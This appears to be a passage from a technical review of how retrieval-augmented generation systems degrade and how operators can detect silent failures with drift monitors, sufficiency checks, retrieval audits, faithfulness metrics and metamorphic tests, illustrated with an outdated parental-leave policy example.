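Measured against BM25, the system that boosts clicked pages declined at a fairly steady pace. Its advantage shrank by about 0.09 per month up to May 2023 and 0.08 per month afterwards. The system with query expansion lost ground mainly in the first two months, when its lead over BM25 fell from 94% to 54%. By August the lead was 45%. Raw scores make the failure look later and more sudden. The click-based system lost 6% between March and May and 25% between May and August, and almost half of the web systems improved between March and May. But BM25 also scored lower in August, so part of the late drop probably came from a harder test.

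In the scientific test, every system's performance fell much more in the last quarter than in the one before. Dense retrieval's performance fell slightly less than BM25's in that quarter, so there is no sign that the embedding model had reached a breaking point.

The scientific collection grew in bursts. Wu and Yang tested a rule that recommends an index update when more than three times the usual number of new documents arrive in a week, or when the index is both old and incomplete. It recommended two updates in the first period, five in the second and one in the third. Bursts triggered all seven in the first two periods, but the largest drop in scores came in the third, so the bursts don't explain it.

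Three scores per test can't show whether the decline is sudden. Each scientific score averages results over a whole quarter, so a week of very poor results would barely change it. The scores also measure only how well documents are ranked, before a generator writes an answer.

The clearest causes of sudden failure are events that happen on a particular date, such as a new rule taking effect on 1 April, a company importing another firm's handbook, or an operator switching the embedding model for questions without rebuilding the index. Any of these can make retrieval fail on the first day, even in a system that responds smoothly to small changes. A slow drift in vocabulary gives the operator more time, unless the model hides the decline by answering from memory or the relevant passages for many similar questions drop out of the top k together.

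### Complaints from systems in use

User complaints often describe sudden failure. In *Severe RAG System Degradation*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a user reports that a Gemini project with its own knowledge base worked for months, then became unusable within about a week. The user says the model began to mix data from different periods, merge unrelated entries and contradict the stored documents. The user blames recent updates and had already moved the project to another platform.

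The complaint is an anecdote, with no test questions, no error rate from before or after, and no record of which passages the system retrieved. The cause could have been an update to the retriever, a new generator, or a knowledge base that gradually became crowded until its owner noticed the trouble. People also tend to report the day a system became unbearable rather than the months in which it slowly got worse. Vendors' claims of stable retrieval deserve the same caution when they come without measurements.

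To tell these explanations apart, an operator would need to rerun a fixed set of questions every week, keep the reference answers up to date, and record the retrieved passages and the date of every change to the corpus, the index and the models. If retrieval and answer scores fell together right after a recorded change, that change would be the likely cause. If retrieval scores had been falling for months before answer scores did, the model had probably been using what it learned in training to answer questions when retrieval failed.

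## How the failure can be detected when answers look normal

A wrong answer can be confident, cited and the same every time, so inspecting the answer alone isn't enough. An operator can also check the incoming questions, the retrieved passages, how well those passages support the answer, and how answers change when the corpus is deliberately edited.

### Monitoring the incoming questions

A drift monitor compares recent questions with a sample from before any shift. Most monitors need someone to choose in advance what to measure. A narrow measure can miss an unexpected change, while a broad one reacts slowly. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adapts the measure as data arrives while still limiting false alarms.

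They treat monitoring as a betting game. Before each new question X_t, an algorithm picks a function f_t that it expects to give higher values after a shift than before. The return on the bet is the function's value for the new question minus its average over m calibration questions Z_i from before the shift:

r_t = f_t(X_t) − (1/m) Σ f_t(Z_i)

The algorithm's wealth M starts at 0 and changes with each question, where λ is the fraction it bets:

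M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ r_t)

The added 1 starts a new bet at every step, because the shift could begin at any time. If nothing has changed, the returns average zero, so no betting strategy is profitable on average. If the alarm is set at a wealth of 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 questions on average, provided the calibration set is large enough. In the experiments, as few as 30 calibration items gave good control of false alarms.

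Suppose f is 1 for questions containing "baby leave" and 0 for all others, 2% of the calibration questions contain the phrase, and λ is 0.5. A question with the phrase multiplies the wealth by 1.49, and any other question multiplies it by 0.99. If 30% of questions contain the phrase after the company buys the foreign firm, the wealth grows by about 12% per question and reaches 1,000 after roughly 60 questions. The algorithm would also need to see some questions before it discovered the phrase.

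On three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm rate. The guarantee assumes independent observations, but questions within a company are often related, since one e-mail about leave can prompt fifty similar questions in an hour.

An alarm shows that the questions have changed, but not that the answers have become worse. Overall accuracy depends on both the mix of questions and the accuracy for each kind:

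accuracy = Σ (share of questions of kind g) × (accuracy on kind g)

A monitor of incoming questions tracks only each topic's share of them. If leave questions rise from 10% to 40% after an announcement, the embedding distribution shifts and the monitor raises an alarm. But if the system answers 90% of every kind of question correctly, accuracy stays at 90%. If the leave rule changes and staff keep asking the same questions, accuracy on parental leave can fall to almost zero while the shares stay the same and the monitor raises no alarm.

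Drift monitoring is useful for detecting new vocabulary, languages and topics. It misses expired rules, and it misses new documents crowding out relevant ones unless the operator also monitors the corpus. After an alarm, the operator still has to label some recent answers to find out whether anything is wrong.

### Checking the passages before the model answers

An operator can't rely on the generator to detect insufficient context. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, prompted 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

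Their alternative, RINSE, scores the evidence before the generator runs. It adds three signals with equal weight, after correcting each for the number of passages:

- **Coverage:** whether some passage supports each part of the question.
- **Answer span:** whether any passage contains text that a small question-answering model prefers to the option "no answer".
- **Combined reading:** whether the internal state of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after reading the top five passages together, resembles its state on sufficient evidence.

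Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from September 2026, scored 78.4% with Joren and colleagues' prompt for judging sufficient context. But this comparison favours a method with a continuous score, because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which tied on 26–57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half a success. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on a data-centre GPU.

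RINSE, used as a filter in front of the 12 generators, reduced the share of questions they answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. At these rates, it prevents more unsupported answers than supported ones only if at least 38% of all questions lack sufficient evidence. A different threshold would change the balance.

A company that tests its sufficiency check by pairing questions about leave with passages about the canteen will overestimate how well the check works, because unrelated passages are easy to detect. Counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with 99.3% accuracy, but the accuracy fell to 57.3% on unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage.

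The large models that Joren and colleagues tested often answered correctly even when the context was insufficient, so refusing all such questions would discard correct answers. Their method, selective generation, uses a simple statistical model to predict whether an answer is wrong, based on the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses.

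Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence raised accuracy among the questions answered by roughly 2 to 10 points over confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10 points for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, where the sufficiency label's weight in the fitted model was zero. Gemma's overall accuracy on Musique was only 18.4%, so its confidence alone may already have identified most of the predictable errors.

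Sufficiency checks are best at catching missing evidence, whether the cause is unfamiliar wording, a crowded corpus or a faulty index. They don't catch outdated evidence, because a page such as the old leave page still counts as sufficient context.

### Auditing what the retriever missed

A sufficiency check examines only what the retriever returned. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe a method from the bank JPMorgan Chase that searches for relevant documents the retriever left out. It works in a loop:

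1. Run the RAG system normally and list the topics in its answer and retrieved documents.
2. Have a language model write five questions about related topics that are missing from the list.
3. Send these questions to the same retriever and collect up to 50 documents for each.
4. Have a judge model label each new document as a new topic, a subtopic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory.
5. Add the new topics and subtopics to the list as gaps, then repeat up to three times or until nothing new turns up.

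If the assistant answers only "You get 16 weeks", the extra questions might be about who qualifies or how much of the leave is paid. On two sets of multi-step questions, 9% and 29% of the relevant documents the audit found were missing from BM25's top 500. Three annotators then read 123 documents that did not appear in the top 500 results of BM25, dense retrieval or a hybrid of the two. By majority vote, the annotators judged that 78.9% of these documents added relevant information to the original answer.

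An audit takes 250–500 model calls and costs $0.59–2.05 per question on the benchmarks, so it suits periodic samples rather than every request. Using a smaller judge and other components cuts the cost by a factor of 4.6 and lowers recall by about half a point.

In three runs on the same 100 questions, recall had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so Joshi and colleagues recommend treating a drop of 5 points or more as real. That threshold is hard to apply in production, where the method is most needed, because measuring recall requires labels showing which documents are relevant, and production systems rarely have them. Without labels, the operator can track the share of topics that count as gaps. On two live systems this share averaged 0.991 and 0.955, and most questions had the maximum of 1, so it had little room to rise if retrieval got worse.

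Re:CAP can reveal incomplete retrieval after a corpus grows, but it can't find information that the corpus lacks. It would probably also miss the new 16-week leave rule. A topic in Re:CAP is a kind of information, not a particular value, so an answer that says 12 weeks already covers the topic "number of weeks". The judge would probably label the 16-week page redundant or contradictory, and neither label counts as a gap.

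### Comparing the answer with its passages

Faithfulness metrics split an answer into separate statements and check each one against the retrieved text. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, and DeepEval, another one, define the score differently:

RAGAS faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

DeepEval faithfulness = statements not contradicted / all statements

The leave assistant's possible answers show the consequences, assuming that both metrics judge every statement correctly.

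| Passages received | Answer | RAGAS | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave only | "I don't have that information." | 0 | 1 |
| Sick leave only | "You get 20 weeks." | 0 | 1 |
| New parental-leave page | "You get 12 weeks." | 0 | 0 |
| Old parental-leave page | "You get 12 weeks." | 1 | 1 |

The middle rows show errors that at least one metric can detect, but the outdated answer in the last row gets a perfect score on both metrics.

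The same problems appear in real scores. In Mohammadi's pilot, RAGAS scored all 20 hand-labelled answers below 1, including five that Mohammadi judged to have no unsupported claims. It counted admissions of missing information as unsupported, so no threshold could separate the good answers from the bad ones. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the opposite problem with DeepEval. A model without any documents scored 0.978, higher than the same model with retrieval (0.893–0.902), because its answers had no documents to contradict.

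In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) tested RAGAS on 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful to their sources. Set to flag scores below 0.7, RAGAS caught only 36.8% of them (95% interval 32.2–41.7%). Among the misses, 38% were answers from parametric memory that ignored the passages, 29% overemphasised some of the retrieved facts, and 21% reasoned wrongly from supported facts. The threshold can also hide errors, because an answer with one false statement and three supported ones scores 0.75 and passes.

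Another table in the thesis gives a detection rate of 71.4% for unfaithful answers. The table covers three toolkits rather than RAGAS alone, which may explain the difference, but Guo doesn't reconcile the two figures. For failures caused by outdated documents, it gives a detection rate of just 3.7%.

A low faithfulness score doesn't show which part of the system is at fault. In Guo's tests, a worse top document lowered the RAGAS score from 0.88 to 0.71, and a weaker generator lowered it to 0.74. The thesis also reports a small experiment in which practitioners had to diagnose a system with both outdated documents and unfaithful answers. Only 3 of the 11 who used standard scores found both faults, compared with 9 of the 11 who had separate measures for each stage.

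### Reading the generator's internal states

Some detectors use the numbers a generator computes while it writes. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, average the hidden states at the most important answer tokens to get a vector a. They convert an embedding of the retrieved text into a vector d of the same length and measure the distance between the two:

distance = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d))

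Σ describes how the differences between such vectors normally vary. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which these differences usually vary little, so an unusual difference increases the distance more. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system flags the answer as unsupported.

On biomedical questions with Llama 3 8B, LatentAudit had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.948 for GPT-4o as a judge. LatentAudit took 0.77 milliseconds per answer, and GPT-4o took about 5.3 seconds. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.722 on the same test, though its ranking can reverse on other kinds of error.

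Most unsupported examples in LatentAudit's main test came from replacing the evidence with contradictory text, which makes the mismatch clear. A harder test included passages that supported only part of the answer. On HotpotQA, LatentAudit's AUROC for separating partly supported answers from supported ones was 0.82–0.86, compared with about 0.99 for contradictions. It may therefore miss partial matches, which also mislead people who check citations.

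LatentAudit needs the generator's hidden states, which in practice means an open-weight model that the operator runs. It also needs labelled examples for calibration, 200 in the main test. Reusing one subject's calibration on another lowered AUROC by 2 to 3 points. A company that uses a commercial model through an API usually can't get hidden states and may not get token probabilities either. It can still use RINSE, which reads the internal state of its own small model, or a judge model that needs only the text.

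More access doesn't solve the problem of outdated evidence. LatentAudit measures how far an answer is from the retrieved text, so an answer of "12 weeks" taken from an outdated page would still be close to its source.

### Requiring several checks to agree

Julka combined checks of the answer, the passages and the retrieval path. His rule accepts an answer only if repeated samples agree, the retrieved passages support it, and the knowledge graph links the question to the answer. For K passages, the second check computes

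risk = (1 − (supporting passages − contradicting passages) / K) / 2

The rule accepted only 7.7% of all answers, but 91.9% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject 923, of which about 626 would be correct. A rejection is therefore a reason to check the answer, but little evidence that it is wrong.

Accuracy among accepted answers fell to 81.6% outside the clinical dataset on which Julka set the thresholds. The graph check may have contributed to the drop, because its AUROC was 0.76 on the clinical questions but 0.38–0.68 on the other datasets where it could be measured. It also can't assess yes-or-no answers, which contain no entity to look up in the graph.

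The rule is most useful against silent errors, but only if at least one check detects the fault. When all five retrieved passages give the outdated figure of 12 weeks, the passage risk is 0, the repeated answers agree, and a graph built from the old page contains the same link, so all three checks miss the error.

### Changing the corpus on purpose

A metamorphic test alters the corpus in a known way and checks how the system's answer changes. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) applies this to RAG with two rules. The answer must keep its meaning if the relevant facts are left intact, and it must reflect the change or acknowledge the conflict if they are altered.

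The researchers used 11 kinds of alteration, including typos, irrelevant sentences, false facts, new passage boundaries and a different embedding model. Some changed the documents before indexing, which tested the whole system. Others changed the passages after retrieval, which isolated the generator. The two approaches revealed largely different faults on four of the five datasets. Altogether, they ran 28,500 tests on a system that normally retrieved one passage and used GPT-5-mini to write the answer. Average violation rates ranged from 4.9% to 10.2% across datasets and approaches. Adding false facts caused the most violations, at 11.5–27.6%.

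When asked what obstacle Emily had faced in her marathon training, the system correctly answered that it was an ankle sprain. After the researchers moved the boundaries between passages, it answered that she had struggled to balance running with a full-time job, although no fact had changed. In another test, they added a false statement about a yoga studio's new classes. The system repeated its old answer even though the retrieved text now contradicted it.

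The tests detected wrong answers with an F1 of 0.927–1.000, compared with 0.570 for the best RAGAS metric. F1 balances the share of alarms that were right against the share of faults found. The comparison is partly circular because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the change, so for harmless alterations, "different from before" and "wrong" mean almost the same thing. On the four financial datasets, both were judged by comparing single numbers, which guaranteed the perfect score. The score of 0.927 is more informative because it came from questions with free-text answers. RAGAS was also designed to score individual answers rather than detect changes between them.

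The rule for false facts also fails a system that sensibly distrusts an isolated, unsourced statement and keeps its original answer. For a company, a realistic policy update with an effective date is a better test than a random contradiction. Metamorphic tests can catch crowding, chunking faults and outdated copies, but only for the questions and changes they include.

### What happens when the leave policy changes

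On 25 March 2026, the company uploads a page granting 16 weeks of parental leave from 1 April. The old page and several copies on team pages remain in the index and fill the top five results, so the assistant keeps answering "You get 12 weeks."

| Check | When it can run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic test on a copy of the full corpus | 25 March | Fires: for a question dated 2 April, the answer is still 12 weeks |
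| Drift monitor | From the announcement onwards | May fire if more staff ask about leave, but would do so even if the answers were correct |
| Re:CAP | At the next audit | Probably finds no gap in the number of weeks |
| Sufficiency check | With each question | Doesn't fire: the old page contains an answer |
| Faithfulness metric or LatentAudit | With each answer | Doesn't fire: the old page supports the answer |
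| Agreement among repeated answers | With each question | Doesn't fire: every answer says 12 weeks |

The metamorphic test detects the error first, before staff receive a wrong answer, but only if the company runs it with each policy update. The test must include the team pages, because with only the new and old handbook pages, the new page would reach the top five and the test might pass. The last three checks never detect this error, however accurate they are.

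Small changes to the example change the result. If the retriever returns both the old and new pages without dates, a good sufficiency check should flag the contradiction. If someone asks "How long is baby leave?" and the retriever misses the parental-leave passage, the sufficiency check is the first to detect the failure. Ranking newer documents higher might bring the 16-week page into the top five, but the copies on team pages may have even later dates.

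If the company never uploads the new page, none of these checks can reveal the correct number, so the person who approves the rule has to add the question, its new answer and the effective date to the test set.
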